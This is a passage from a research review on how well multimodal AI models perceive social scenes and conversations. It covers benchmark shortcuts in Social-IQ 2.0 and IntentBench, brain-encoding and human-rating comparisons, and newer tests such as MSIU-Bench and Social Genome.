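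The large benefit from sound is interesting because LXMERT takes no audio, but it may not come from tone of voice. Because the wrong options come from other videos, a model that heard only women's voices could reject an answer about boys without any insight into anyone's feelings. The score of 37.7% with all the inputs suggests that training was unreliable. Guo and colleagues note that the transcripts were about five times as long as the other inputs and may have overwhelmed them. They ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

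### Making a model depend on the video

Better language models made the problem worse. Video-LLaVA, a multimodal language model with seven billion parameters, can learn to answer 77.8% of the original Social-IQ 2.0 questions from the wording alone. In *VEGAS*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2025) built on Video-LLaVA to make a model meant to rely more on the video.

Video-LLaVA receives a few evenly spaced frames, which can easily miss a short glance or gesture. VEGAS considers 32 frames and selects the eight that seem most relevant to the question. Another component restores information about their order, because two people touching can look like one hitting the other if the frames are out of sequence. The researchers trained the selection on other collections, partly by joining three unrelated clips and asking about one of them. They then fine-tuned the models on Social-IQ 2.0, training first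 a small set of added parameters and then all of the language model's parameters.

| Input | Video-LLaVA | VEGAS | Video-LLaVA, full training | VEGAS, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 69.6 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 30.5 |
| Question and answers | 77.8 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Question, answers and video | 77.3 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| All of these and subtitles | 79.2 | 80.9 | 75.5 | 76.4 |

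Li and colleagues emphasise that the video's contribution rose from −0.4 points in Video-LLaVA to 9.3 in VEGAS, and to 26.2 with full training. It rose because VEGAS did much worse without the video. Accuracy with the video also fell, from 77.3% to 75.5%, and from 74.8% to 73.7% with full training.

VEGAS's extra dependence on the video could still be useful, because a model that relies on the footage is less likely to ignore it when a question's wording suggests the wrong answer. That would matter for a care robot or a moderator. Researchers would have to confirm this by testing VEGAS on questions where the usual wording patterns mislead. On the ordinary questions, the extra dependence did not improve accuracy until subtitles were added, and then VEGAS scored only 1.7 points higher than Video-LLaVA.

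The researchers also removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 graded these answers and could see all four original options. Before any training on Social-IQ, VEGAS got 46.1% right with the question and video, and Video-LLaVA got 42.2%. VEGAS scored 66.0% in another comparison where the grader saw only the right answer, so these figures depend heavily on the grader's instructions. Still, written answers expose a model that picks the right option for a bad reason. According to *AIRIS* (2026), a later test, Social Genome, checks whether a model's social inferences rest on evidence in the recording and relevant outside knowledge.

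### Broken questions in IntentBench

de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, examined a newer test with the same roots. IntentBench has 2,689 questions, and 87% of them come from Social-IQ 2.0. The others ask which emotions a person is showing or whether a speaker is lying. Another team had released it together with HumanOmniV2, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

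IntentBench was meant to exclude easy questions. Its developers used GPT-4o without the video to find difficult material, and replaced easy wrong options with right answers to other questions about the same video. This replacement affected 54% of the questions from Social-IQ 2.0. Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of replacement for the harder version of DeSIQ.

De Vries and colleagues gave those questions and their options to four small language models, without the video or sound. They counted a question as answerable from text alone if all four models chose the right option, which happened for 616 questions, or 23% of the whole test. Four models guessing independently among four options would all be right less than half a percent of the time.

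The attempt to make the test harder failed for text-only models. The share of questions that all four models answered correctly was 26.1% for the altered Social-IQ questions, 24.4% for the same questions with their original options, and 24.2% for a random sample of other Social-IQ 2.0 questions. One reason was that the makers selected whole videos rather than individual questions, so they kept the easy questions about difficult videos.

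The replacements made the test harder for models given the video. On the affected questions, HumanOmniV2 scored 75.9% with the new options and 88.1% with the original ones. De Vries and colleagues think the score fell because the new options are true statements about the video. That suggests the model was partly choosing options that fitted the scene rather than ones that answered the question. If so, its high score on the original options overstated its understanding, because the wrong options there were usually false as well as irrelevant.

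About 7% of the test's questions were broken. Some had a "right" answer such as "this is a test" or "N/A (Wrong video clip)". Others had two right answers, such as a plain "yes" and a "yes" with a reason. Most of the 192 faults came from Social-IQ 2.0 itself, but the replacements caused 57. De Vries and colleagues checked the most suspicious-looking questions first and stopped after 300 sound ones in a row. By then they had read more than half of the questions but not all, so a few broken ones probably remain. *EmotionHallucer* (2025), another test based on Social-IQ 2.0, also had to filter out ambiguous or poorly defined questions.

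The corrected test, IntentBench-Prime, has two versions. The "clean" version leaves out the broken questions. The "hard" version also leaves out questions that all four language models could answer, leaving 1,899. Even on the hard version, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 46.9% from the text alone, well above the 28% expected from guessing.

(The same model scored only 25.4% on Social-IQ 2.0 in the comparison with OmniSapiens. It gets 64.5% on IntentBench's Social-IQ questions with video and sound, a gap far too large for small changes to the options to explain. The two teams probably posed or graded the questions differently.)

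### Direct answers beat written reasoning

HumanOmniV2 is built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and was trained partly with reinforcement learning. For each question, it summarizes the relevant context, then writes out its reasoning, then gives the answer. Its developers hoped this would stop the model from overlooking context or jumping to conclusions.

De Vries and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on the same questions but trained it to output only the letter of the answer. They also tested the models on WorldSense and Daily-Omni, two general tests of video with sound that were not used in training.

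| Model | IntentBench-Prime, hard | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 63.2 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| HumanOmniV2, with reasoning | 66.9 | 47.1 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 70.4 | 48.8 | 65.2 |

The direct model performed best on all three. It took 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 8.3 seconds for HumanOmniV2, and the researchers estimated that the reasoning model cost about eleven times as much to train. In Xu and colleagues' meme experiment, training on explanations and labels together similarly gave lower accuracy than training on labels alone.

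Some of the gain on IntentBench-Prime must come from learning the habits of Social-IQ's question writers. That can't explain the gains on the other two tests, so the training also taught the model something more general, even if only how to handle multiple-choice questions about video. HumanOmniV2's result on Daily-Omni is more worrying, because the model did worse there than before its training.

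Reasoning may still help with social questions. The experiment compares one main reasoning model with one direct model, both built on the same seven-billion-parameter system. A small model may write a poor summary and then reason from its own mistakes, which a stronger model might avoid. The result does show that a reasoning model's improvement over its starting point isn't enough to show that the reasoning helped. Researchers also need to compare it with a model fine-tuned on the same questions without reasoning.

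### How much does the video add?

In the last experiment, de Vries and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. One received only the questions and answer options. Another also received a caption of the video, which a separate model had produced without access to the questions. The third received the video and its sound. To save time, they trained all three on a smaller collection, so the video version scores 69.5% here instead of 70.4%. The results are for the hard version of the test.

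| | Questions only | With captions | With video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 46.9 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 62.0 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

After fine-tuning, the version that never received video scored only 7.5 points below the version that did. It nearly matched the original model with the video, at 63.2%. The patterns were strongest in the emotion questions, where the model picks one or more of six emotions. Fine-tuning raised the questions-only score on these from 37.7 to 75.8, above the original model's 71.4 with the clips. About 200 training examples from the same emotion collection were apparently enough for the model to learn which labels were likely to be right.

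The model still got useful information from the video. Before fine-tuning, when it hadn't yet learned this test's patterns, adding video and sound to the text raised its score by 16.3 points on the hard version. That gain is partly due to filtering, because the hard version leaves out questions that language models can answer easily. On the clean version, which keeps those questions, the video added 9.9 points.

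The smaller difference after fine-tuning may also understate how often the video influences the model's answers. Suppose a model can answer a question from either a man's frown or a pattern in the wording. Once it has learned the pattern, it can answer correctly without the video, even if it could still have used the frown. The 7.5 points measure how many more questions a model gets right when it has the video, which could be well below the share in which the video influences its answer. Shuffling the videos given to the trained model, as Gat and colleagues did, would measure that influence more directly.

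Captions worked almost as well as the video. The 0.9-point difference is about 17 questions, so it could easily be chance. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that current models extract little from a video beyond what a general caption contains. That may be true, but two other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that a good caption contains enough information to answer the question. If it says that a woman crosses her arms and turns away while her husband apologises, a reader can often explain how she feels without seeing the video. In that case the model has still used visual information, but in written form, and the questions don't need more detail. Researchers could check this by asking people to answer the questions from the captions alone. If people did much worse with captions than with videos, the captions would be missing something that matters.

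The other explanation is that the captioning model is also built on Qwen2.5-Omni. If that system's vision component misses a quick glance, the glance is lost both from the caption and to the model that receives the video, so the two versions would score about the same. Repeating the experiment with a different captioning model, or with captions written by people, would help to separate these explanations. A stronger base model might also get more from the video than this one, which dates from early 2025.

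### Detecting lies

The 200 deception clips are the part of IntentBench that comes closest to testing hidden mental states. The model has to decide whether a speaker is lying, and the impression the speaker gives isn't enough to decide that, because a good liar may look the same as an honest speaker.

No model did well, and de Vries and colleagues describe all of the scores as close to chance. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 61.2% before fine-tuning, and the direct-answer model scored 58.2%. HumanOmniV2 scored 60.2% in their run, although its developers had reported 64.0%.

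Of the three versions trained on the smaller collection, the one without any video scored 60.0%, the one with captions 60.5%, and the one with video and sound 60.7%. Four clips failed to load, leaving 196, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores is one or two clips. Without video or sound, the first version had no basis for judging an individual clip, so it probably reached 60.0% by giving the more common answer most of the time.

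The same training that raised the emotion score from 71.4 to 86.8 barely changed the deception score, which went from 61.2% to 60.7%. The clips may contain few reliable signs of lying, and people also find lies hard to detect from a recording. Without a human score for these clips, the result can't show whether the models missed something a careful viewer would notice. It also comes from a small set of clips and a single base model.

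## Models compared with people watching three-second social scenes

A model can do well on Social-IQ by learning what right answers look like. Researchers can remove that shortcut by asking people to rate scenes and testing whether a model's internal numbers predict the ratings, because there are no answer options to learn from. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models this way in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, using 250 silent three-second clips, each showing two people.

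The experiment tests social perception. It doesn't ask what the people in the clips believe or what they will do next.

### From a network's activations to a human rating

The clips show everyday events such as babies crying, people drumming and people fishing. At least ten people rated each clip on each feature, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The features were the size of the scene, the distance between the two people, how much they face each other, whether they act on an object, whether they act jointly, whether they communicate, and how pleasant and how intense the scene is. (Psychologists call the last two valence and arousal.)

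Most of the models can't give ratings, so Garcia and colleagues looked for the ratings in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes:

1. They ran each clip through a model and recorded the activations of every layer. Image models received seven frames, and the researchers averaged the results.
2. They compressed each layer's activations to about 4,700 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how far apart the clips are.
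3. They fitted a linear map from these numbers to the human ratings, using 200 of the clips.
4. They chose the layer that worked best on held-out parts of those 200 clips.
5. They predicted the ratings of the other 50 clips and measured the correlation with the real ones.

The linear map multiplies each number in a clip's list x by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting it means finding the weights w that minimise

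$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where y_i is the average human rating of clip i. With thousands of weights and only 200 clips, a map could fit the known ratings perfectly and fail on new clips. The second term discourages this by penalising large weights, and α sets how strongly.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the ratings, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. Raters disagree somewhat, so the realistic maximum is their level of agreement with one another. A linear map can only weight and add what a layer already contains, so a high score shows that the layer holds the information in a readily usable form. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing.

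### Ratings of the scene and ratings of the people

The study included 348 image models, eight video models and over 20 language models. The language models received only written captions of the clips. 150 online participants watched the clips and wrote these one-sentence captions, at least five per clip, and the researchers used the models' embeddings of them.

The table compares the image model and the language model that scored highest on average. The image model is CLIP's image encoder, and the language model is MiniLM, a small network that turns sentences into embeddings.

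| Rating | CLIP, from frames | MiniLM, from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Acting on an object | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Valence | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Arousal | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Many vision models predicted the size of the scene about as well as the raters' agreement allowed, but did much worse on most of the social ratings. For every rating of actions, interaction or feeling, the best model was a language model, even though image models outnumbered language models by more than ten to one and so had more chances to come first by luck. Image models came first on the three spatial ratings, which include whether people face each other.

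Among the image models, Garcia and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers over older convolutional networks, for larger models, or for models trained with text as well as pictures. Bigger language models didn't do better either, and OpenAI's large GPT-3 embeddings scored below MiniLM on average.

### What the captions contributed

The captions' success is weaker evidence of what language models can do than it seems, because the people who wrote the captions had already watched the clips and worked out what was going on. Their instructions were to describe "the actions and interactions of the people". Given a caption about two women talking, a model only has to link talking with communication. Garcia and colleagues were surprised that the language models didn't score higher.

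They also altered the captions to find out which words mattered. Removing nouns or verbs made most predictions worse, but shuffling the words significantly affected predictions of only two ratings, the size of the scene and acting jointly. The language models therefore succeeded mostly without information about who did what to whom, which Winoground requires. The ratings seldom depend on that information, because "communicating" and "acting jointly" describe the pair and are equally true if the two people change places.

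The caption scores are best read as a target for vision models. They show how much of people's social judgment can be recovered from a sentence or two of description, and vision models recover less from the clip itself.

### The lateral visual stream

The dataset also includes functional MRI brain scans of four people watching the clips. These scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells. Garcia and colleagues used the same procedure to predict each brain region's response.

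Textbooks describe two visual pathways, a ventral one for recognising objects and scenes and a dorsal one often associated with space and movement. *From Multimodal Sensorimotor Integration to Semantic Networks* describes a recent proposal for a third, the lateral stream, which specialises in perceiving people in motion. It runs from the primary visual cortex through a motion area (MT) and a body area (EBA) to the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a long groove on the side of the brain. Other researchers regard this route as a branch of the ventral pathway, used for recognising actions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* supports a distinct lateral route and finds that it responds most strongly to biological and social content.

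The table gives correlations for the video and image models that best fit the brain overall, and for hand-engineered features from the study that collected the scans.

| Region | Video model (X3D) | Image model (BEiT) | Hand-engineered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion area (MT) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Body area (EBA) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Posterior STS | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Anterior STS | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
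| Face area, ventral | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Place area, ventral | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Many vision models matched the measured responses in the ventral stream as closely as the reliability of the scans allowed, but they fell short in the lateral stream. In the STS, at the far end of the lateral stream, neither of these two networks was clearly better than the hand-engineered features.

Language models had predicted the social ratings best, but they were not the best at predicting responses in any brain region. This makes it unlikely that these regions encode only the information a caption would contain. On average, video models predicted responses better than image models in the motion and body areas and the posterior STS. Garcia and colleagues conclude that future models should represent people, objects and their relations over time.

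The importance of motion is less certain. All the models trained on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, were video models, so their advantage could come from processing movement or from training on human actions. *The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception* found that the body area and the posterior STS respond more to interacting bodies than to non-interacting ones, and that this difference is about the same in still and moving scenes. Movement raised overall activity in these regions, and video models may have predicted that general response without being any better at recognising an interaction.

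### What the comparison left out

With only 50 test clips, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. Comparisons between averages over hundreds of models are more reliable than any single score, but they all depend on the same 50 clips. The study also included only eight video models, too few to show what video training can achieve.

Garcia and colleagues tested the image and text halves of multimodal models separately, which is the study's most important limitation for understanding LXMERT. No model combined a clip with a sentence about it through attention, so the study did not directly test cross-attention. Its results for image models do suggest that a better way of combining inputs won't help much if the visual features lack the social information. LXMERT's features come from a detector trained on objects and attributes, and many models in the study had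 similar training.

Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Visio-Linguistic Brain Encoding*, tested LXMERT's combined output, but on still pictures. In their main dataset, four people viewed thousands of photographs of objects and scenes during brain scans. LXMERT predicted the brain responses about as well as convolutional networks did, and VisualBERT did significantly better in every region except the early visual cortex. The multimodal models received a caption or label with each picture, which the viewers did not. However, simply placing the outputs of an image model and a text model side by side gave predictions that were among the worst, so having the text doesn't by itself explain the multimodal models' better results.

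Oota and colleagues used the best layer of each convolutional network but the last layer of each transformer, which may have put LXMERT at a disadvantage. According to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), another study found that the middle layers of a multimodal video transformer predicted brain activity best. In any case, the brain regions in this dataset process objects and scenes, so the result is weak evidence about social perception. To test LXMERT on social perception, researchers would have to give it the social clips' frames and captions together and check whether it predicts the ratings better than the captions alone do.

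### Twelve numbers about two bodies

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) asked whether the vision models lacked simple information about people's 3D poses. They used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each body, such as joints and facial landmarks. Averaged over each clip, these positions give 270 numbers for two people. They then reduced these to 12, with three coordinates for the position of each person's face and three for its direction.

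The full set of body points predicted people's ratings better than most of the 351 vision models did.

| Rating | Lead over the average vision model | Models outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 93% |
| Distance between people | 0.05 | 74% |
| Facing each other | 0.25 | 99% |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 76% |
| Acting jointly | 0.27 | 98% |

The 12 numbers did almost as well, with correlations only 0.03 lower on average. When Qin and Isik removed depth and kept only the flat positions and directions, the correlations fell by 0.29. This is a problem for LXMERT because its box coordinates include neither depth nor facing direction.

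The lead over the vision models was statistically significant only for ratings of whether people face each other, which a set of features that includes facing direction ought to predict. The researchers also had to drop 26 clips because the software couldn't track both bodies, often when someone was partly hidden. A pose-based method would presumably do worst on clips such as these.

Adding the 12 numbers to a vision model's activations gave stronger evidence. It raised the average correlation by 0.29 for facing, 0.15 for communicating and 0.08 for acting jointly. The addition should have made little difference if the models had already encoded the positions and directions in a form that a linear map can read. Models whose activations revealed more about pose also predicted the social ratings better, but they did not predict the size of the scene any better.

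Information can be present in a network and still be hard to extract. The pose software is itself a neural network, and although its final output was useful, its internal activations predicted the ratings worse than the average vision model did. Ordinary vision models seem to lack an explicit account of where people are and which way they face. Qin and Isik point out that such an account won't be enough for judging motives and intentions. Their averaging also discards timing, so it can't show whether one person turned away before or after the other spoke.

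Their results also complicate the finding that training with text makes no difference, because four CLIP image encoders have the highest average scores of all the vision models. But CLIP learned from far more pictures than most of the others, so the captions may not be the reason. The scores are also noisy. The largest of these encoders scored 0.63 on communicating here but 0.49 in the study by Garcia and colleagues, with slightly fewer clips and small changes to the procedure.

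### Training on people's sense of similarity

Training a model on human judgments and measuring how much it improves is another way to find out what it lacks. Isik's group collected tens of thousands of judgments by showing participants three of the clips at a time and asking them to pick the odd one out. If people often pick the same clip from a set, they see the other two as similar, even if they can't say why.

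In a first analysis, Garcia and Isik (2025) found in *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* that caption embeddings matched people's similarity judgments better than image or video models did. Among the social and visual features, ratings of intimacy were the best single predictor, apparently because people tended to group clips that showed children. The judgments therefore reflect who is in the scene as well as how they interact, and a caption that mentions a baby makes a child's presence very easy to detect.

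Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, then fine-tuned vision models on the judgments. The work first appeared in October 2025, and a later version added newer models. It uses 49,484 judgments from 245 people. Suppose people picked clip k as the odd one out from clips i, j and k. With d for the distance between two clips' embeddings, the penalty is

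$$\max\{0,\;d(i,j)-d(i,k)+0.2\}$$

If the similar pair is 0.5 apart and the odd clip is 0.6 from clip i, the penalty is 0.1. Training reduces the penalty by moving the similar clips together and the odd one away, until the odd clip is at least 0.2 farther from clip i than the similar clip is. A second penalty compares the pattern of distances among 24 clips with the human pattern. The researchers trained small added matrices, less than 2% of each model's parameters, and kept 50 clips for testing.

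The scores below are R², the square of the rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's. The best caption model scored 0.134, against a ceiling of 0.213 set by the agreement between two halves of the human data.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, a smaller version | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 0.127 | 0.156 |
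| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |

All five models improved with tuning, and all but VideoMAE then scored higher than the captions. V-JEPA 2.1's improvement over its starting score is much larger than chance would explain. Its lead over the captions is less certain, because the 95% interval for its tuned score, 0.109 to 0.216, includes the captions' score of 0.134.

Garcia and Isik checked whether the model had learned only information found in captions. They trained a copy of V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way on similarities between caption embeddings, and it reached only 0.123. They also gave captions and pictures together to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small multimodal language model. It scored 0.128 without tuning, slightly below the best model given captions alone. This is the closest these studies come to testing a fused representation on the social clips, but it's a weak test because the best caption model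 was built to compare sentences and Qwen was not.

The tuning also helped V-JEPA 2.1 with cartoon-like videos in which two geometric shapes, without faces or bodies, move around as if helping, chasing or blocking each other. A simple classifier trained on 400 of these videos used the model's embeddings to label the relationship in another 100 as friendly, neutral or hostile. It was right 55% of the time with the original model and 81% with the tuned one, close to the human agreement of about 83%. The tuned model must have become better at representing how two things move in relation to each other, which counts against the possibility that the tuning taught the models little more than to notice children and other common contents of the three-second videos.

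This suggests that pretrained video models already contain much of the necessary information but give it little weight. They are trained to distinguish actions such as dancing and cooking, or to predict missing parts of a video, and neither task requires information about how two people get on. Training on a few hundred clips and a modest number of human choices changed that weighting. However, the choices came mostly from young people at an American university, and people elsewhere might group the same scenes differently.

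### Training on brain responses to *Friends*

In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) used brain activity to train TVLT, a transformer that processes video frames and sound together, without text. Mohit Bansal, who designed LXMERT with Hao Tan, also helped design TVLT. Six people had watched the sitcom *Friends* in a scanner. For each viewer, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the response in that person's STS from about 12 seconds of an episode at a time. They trained the models on three seasons and tested them on a fourth.

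After tuning, the models predicted STS activity in new episodes significantly better. They also improved at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even when the researchers removed clips from *Friends*. A control model trained on the same episodes without the brain data did worse, so the gain didn't come just from training on more sitcom episodes.

On CMU-MOSEI, the collection of people giving opinions to a camera, tuning did not significantly improve recognition of emotion or sentiment overall. Policzer and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit doesn't extend to unfamiliar settings. The choice of test may also have contributed, because most of the useful information in CMU-MOSEI is in the words, which TVLT has to pick out from the raw sound. Better use of faces or tone of voice might barely affect the score.

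The brain data evidently contained something useful that the model hadn't learned from the episodes alone, perhaps which moments of a conversation need a second interpretation. But scanning is expensive, and only 100 to 700 measurement points per viewer were reliable enough to use. The odd-one-out judgments are much cheaper to collect, and training on them also helped with a less familiar kind of scene. No one has compared the two methods on the same test.

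### Asking a multimodal language model for ratings

Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, tested a stronger one and found much better agreement with people. They asked GPT-4.1 to rate 468 stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films, on 138 social features, from crying to moral righteousness. They analysed 136 features, because human raters saw no sign of the other two. The model gave its ratings directly, so the researchers didn't need to fit a mapping to human data. For each clip, it received eight frames and a transcript.

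The table gives correlations averaged across the features. It compares GPT-4.1's ratings with the average ratings of ten people, one person's ratings with the average of the others, and five people's ratings with those of another five.

| | GPT-4.1 | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stills | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Clips | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1's ratings were averages over five runs, so it is fairer to compare them with the ratings from groups of five people. The model matched those groups on stills, where it had no transcript. This is strong evidence that a model trained on pictures and text can learn to judge social scenes roughly as people do. However, it may have recognised some of the films, which would have given it information beyond what the frame showed.

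People agreed with one another more about clips than about stills, while GPT-4.1's agreement with them stayed the same. It may have missed what happened between the eight frames or what the voices conveyed. Its correlation with people was 0.93 for "crying" but only 0.27 for "ignoring someone", which depends on one person failing to respond to another. It also did worse than a single person at judging yelling and whispering, which a transcript doesn't record.

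Not all multimodal language models show such agreement. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) reports that ratings from two open models, LLaDA-V and Qwen3-VL, of how much a film scene involves characters' mental states were fairly consistent with people's. But for the animated film *Despicable Me*, ratings from Google's Gemma 3 were negatively correlated with people's.

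## Current multimodal models on conversations between several people

GPT-4.1's ratings of film scenes agreed well with people's, but each rating described a whole scene. A robot in a waiting room must track who just spoke, to whom, and when the conversation turned to someone else. Several recent tests measure these abilities in models that take in video and often sound. Unlike LXMERT, these models receive the order of events and, in some cases, the voices.

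### How MSIU-Bench divides up a conversation

*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) divides conversation understanding into 24 tasks at three levels: who is speaking, whom they are addressing or talking about, and how these roles change. A model can succeed at one level and fail at the next. For example, if a woman asks a friend whether "she" is coming too, a model may identify the speaker but confuse the friend with the person they are discussing.

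Most questions use video from wearable cameras, with labels for four states: the wearer is speaking, someone is speaking to the wearer, someone is speaking to another person, or there is only background activity with no clear addressee. The rest use recordings of social deduction games such as Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who is lying. The game tasks follow *Modeling Multimodal Social Interactions* (2024), which introduced three of them: identifying the person addressed, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and filling in a player's hidden name.

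The collection has 40,417 questions about 4,260 clips, which last about 19 seconds on average. Human reviewers checked the answers against the recordings. The main score, called Core, averages the model's scores on 12 tasks in which it must name a person, a state or a change. Nine other tasks use yes-or-no questions, and in three more the model chooses the best of four descriptions. Du and colleagues tested 21 models on 8,116 of the questions. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

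| Model | Core | Yes or no | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 66.4 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | 46.3 | 66.9 | 63.1 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B (2026) | 45.7 | 67.9 | 48.3 |
| D-ORCA-8B-0210 (2026) | 37.6 | 68.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (2025) | 28.6 | 55.1 | 52.4 |

Guessing would score about 27% on Core if all the questions about players have four options, as the published examples do. Several small models scored close to that. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was far ahead of the rest, but the comparison includes no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't show the best that current systems can do.

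Du and colleagues report no human score, so it is hard to judge how much of the missing 34 points is due to the models' limitations. Some addressees may be unclear even to a careful viewer. The paper also reports no text-only baseline, although the dialogue can narrow down the answers. In one example, the model has to identify which of four players remarked that Player0 lies the most. Player0 is an unlikely speaker, so a model can rule out one option from the text alone.

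### Where the strongest model goes wrong

Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.7% on the Core tasks about who is speaking and 74.5% on those about addressees and references, but only 46.9% on changes during a clip. In one of the tasks about changes, the model had to identify which of 12 possible changes took place, if any, and it answered 25.9% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of change.

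| Change during the clip | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Someone speaks to the wearer, then the wearer speaks | 64.7% |
| The wearer speaks, then someone speaks to the wearer | 58.8% |
| Someone speaks to another person, then someone speaks to the wearer | 25.0% |
| Someone speaks to the wearer, then someone speaks to another person | 13.7% |

In the two easier cases, the wearer's voice starts or stops. In the harder ones, the wearer is silent throughout, and the model has to detect from words, gaze or posture that the remarks are now addressed to someone else. A robot would need the same cues when a patient turns away from it to ask her daughter something.

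The model also tended to classify the wearer as involved in an exchange. It did so wrongly in 101 of the 150 cases where the wearer was not involved, but missed only 4% of the cases where the wearer was. Its overall accuracy was still 85%, because most of the examples did involve the wearer. In a waiting room where half of the remarks were addressed to other people, the same error rates would give only 64% accuracy.

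Video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B scored higher overall than Gemini 4 Argon at identifying who is speaking at the end of a clip, with 79.2% against 71.7%. But it recognised the wearer as the speaker in only one of 18 cases, while Gemini did so in 16.

Gemini might do better with more frames or higher resolution. Du and colleagues gave it one frame per second at the low-resolution setting, which could easily miss a quick turn of the head or the direction of a glance. The results don't distinguish errors caused by this missing detail from failures to interpret what the frames did show.

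### What training on the benchmark improves

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 28,332 questions from the same collection, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Core accuracy rose by 25 to 31 points. D-ORCA reached 63.0%, close to Gemini's 66.4%, and Gemma-4-12B rose from 28.4% to 59.2%.

Part of the improvement came from learning which answers were common. Balanced accuracy guards against this by calculating accuracy separately for each possible answer, then averaging the results. The table gives the gains on Core in percentage points.

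| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.8 | 19.9 |
| D-ORCA-8B-0210 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 30.8 | 2.6 |

Gemma and D-ORCA evidently learned something about the conversations, while most of Qwen's gain disappears on the fairer measure. But there is reason to doubt D-ORCA's progress on changes over time. Its score on the Core tasks at that level rose from 17.1% to 66.4%, but its score on yes-or-no questions about the same kinds of change rose only from 60.5% to 61.8%. A model that had learned to follow the changes should have improved at both.

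Training helped least with linking speech to the right person. D-ORCA gained about six points both on matching a line to its speaker and on finding that speaker in the picture, but remained more than 30 points behind Gemini on each. This skill may depend on how well a model associates voices and lip movements with particular people. LoRA could do little to improve that here because it adjusted only the language model. Without this skill, progress on the other tasks is less useful, since a robot that detects a new request still has to identify who made it.

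### Checking reasons and descriptions

Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their answers step by step in *SOCIAL GENOME*, because a correct choice among four answers doesn't show which cues a model used. They used 1,486 questions and 272 videos from Social-IQ 2.0, a dataset in which a model can answer many questions from the wording alone. For each question, a person wrote an explanation, labelled every step as visual, verbal or vocal evidence, and marked whether it used outside knowledge. One step might be that a woman moved back with her mouth open, and the next that people often do this when surprised. About half of the 5,777 steps used outside knowledge.

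People answered 85.3% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, from 2024, scored 74.4%, and GPT-4o scored 71.0%. To compare the explanations, the researchers turned each step into an embedding and measured the similarity between model steps e and human steps h by the cosine, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\cos(e_i,h_j)$$

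For each of the model's n steps, the formula takes the similarity to the closest human step, then averages these n values. If a model gives two steps whose highest similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, it scores 0.55. No model averaged above 0.5.

The low scores suggest that models and people cite different evidence, but the measure is rough. It compares a model's explanation with one person's, not with the video, so a model loses credit for citing a real cue that the person didn't mention. Each question has only one human explanation, so we don't know how similar two people's would be. Video-ChatGPT had the highest step similarity in most settings, though it answered far fewer questions correctly than the leading models. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the stated reasons had produced the answer.

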